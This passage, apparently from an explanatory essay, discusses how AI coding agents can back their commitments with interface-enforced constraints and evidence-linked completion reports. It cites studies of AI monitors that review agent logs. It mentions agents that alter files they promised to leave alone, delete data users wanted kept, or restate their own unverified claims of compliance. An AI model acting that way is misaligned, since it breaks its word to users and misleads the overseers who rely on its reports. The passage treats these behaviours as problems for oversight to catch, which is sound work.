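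An agent sounds half-hearted if it promises to leave the contracts alone but adds that it alters a contract in 8 per cent of reviews. To avoid this, the agent could make the commitment and the interface (the software through which the user works with the agent) could show the record: "In tests, this agent altered a file in 8 per cent of similar reviews." The interface is also the better source on permissions, because it can read them from the system that enforces them. The agent is better placed to report what it discovers during the task, such as the six old files.

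*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose interface already makes part of this distinction. When a developer writes a rule, the interface classifies it as either a hard constraint, which the software enforces, or guidance, which is passed to the model, and shows the developer the classification to confirm. A ban on writing to a particular folder becomes a constraint, while a request to reuse existing code becomes guidance. A user who typed "don't edit the contracts" would learn at once whether the software would enforce the rule. At the end of a session, the interface also lists the pauses triggered by its own rules separately from those the agent chose to make.

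In a test of 11 operations, Hedwig paused at all four changes that a cautious developer would have wanted to review, and at two others. Claude Code, which had the same preferences only as written instructions, paused at two of the four. These results are preliminary because the test was small, the developer was simulated, and another model judged which pauses were necessary.

Hedwig also learns to pause less where a developer has repeatedly approved similar changes. That should please engineers who dislike interruptions, and 11 of the 21 whom Shukla and colleagues surveyed preferred check-ins at key milestones. But many people approve requests without reading them, so the interface could relax its oversight because of approvals given without review.

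The company that sells an agent often builds its interface too, so the interface isn't a neutral source either. Its wording also affects what users think the doubt is about. In Kim's experiment, 20.7 per cent of people who saw first-person hedges attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4 per cent of those who saw impersonal ones. "Files may change during processing" would similarly let users think that the files were the problem, while "This agent may edit files" makes it clear that they need to watch the agent.

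### Reports that link each claim to evidence

The agent can attach evidence to each claim in its completion report. It could support "I read all forty contracts" with a log of the files it opened, "I changed none of them" with checksums that a separate script computed before and after the work, and each renewal date with the relevant clause and its page number. The user can then check the claims that matter most to her without going through the whole log.

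Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested a way of organising such evidence. Their method sorts an agent's log into groups, each containing a user's request, the actions that followed and the agent's response, and records where every item came from. The sorting uses no language model, so no model can invent an entry. They then gave the sorted log to AI monitors, models that look for decisions a user should verify. One such decision is deleting saved data while tidying up, when the user wanted to keep it.

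Across eight models, the sorted evidence usually helped the monitors identify such decisions and find the relevant part of the log, but they still missed a lot. In 100 real coding sessions, where the monitors saw only what had happened before the user objected, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures. Sun and colleagues tested monitors rather than people, so it is unclear whether users would check more or catch more with evidence in this form.

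A link's value also depends on what it leads to. The method counts paragraphs of the agent's own replies as evidence, alongside the results of its actions. If "I changed none of them" links to an earlier message in which the agent wrote "No changes made", the link shows only that the agent made the same claim twice. People may not follow links at all. One of Kim's participants assumed an answer was right if the title of a linked page agreed with it. A completion report should therefore display the result of the independent check, such as "40 of 40 checksums match", and include the link for anyone who wants to verify it.

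### What developers ask of their models

Developers' written guidance supports both keeping commitments and being candid about them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. It includes "doing what you say you'll do" among the standards of a good professional, and says Claude should be honest about what it did and did not do and open about how it expects to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, said in late 2025 that an assistant should be forthright about its confidence, capabilities and actions, and should admit unprompted if it goes beyond what the user authorised.

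By these standards, an agent that has good reason to expect an 8 per cent violation rate should not tell the user only "I won't change anything", even if it intends to comply. The principles do not specify how small a risk is still worth mentioning. The checking rule suggests that an agent should mention any risk large enough to change what the user ought to do. That threshold is much lower for signed originals than for duplicates. If the agent does not know which kind the folder contains, it can ask.
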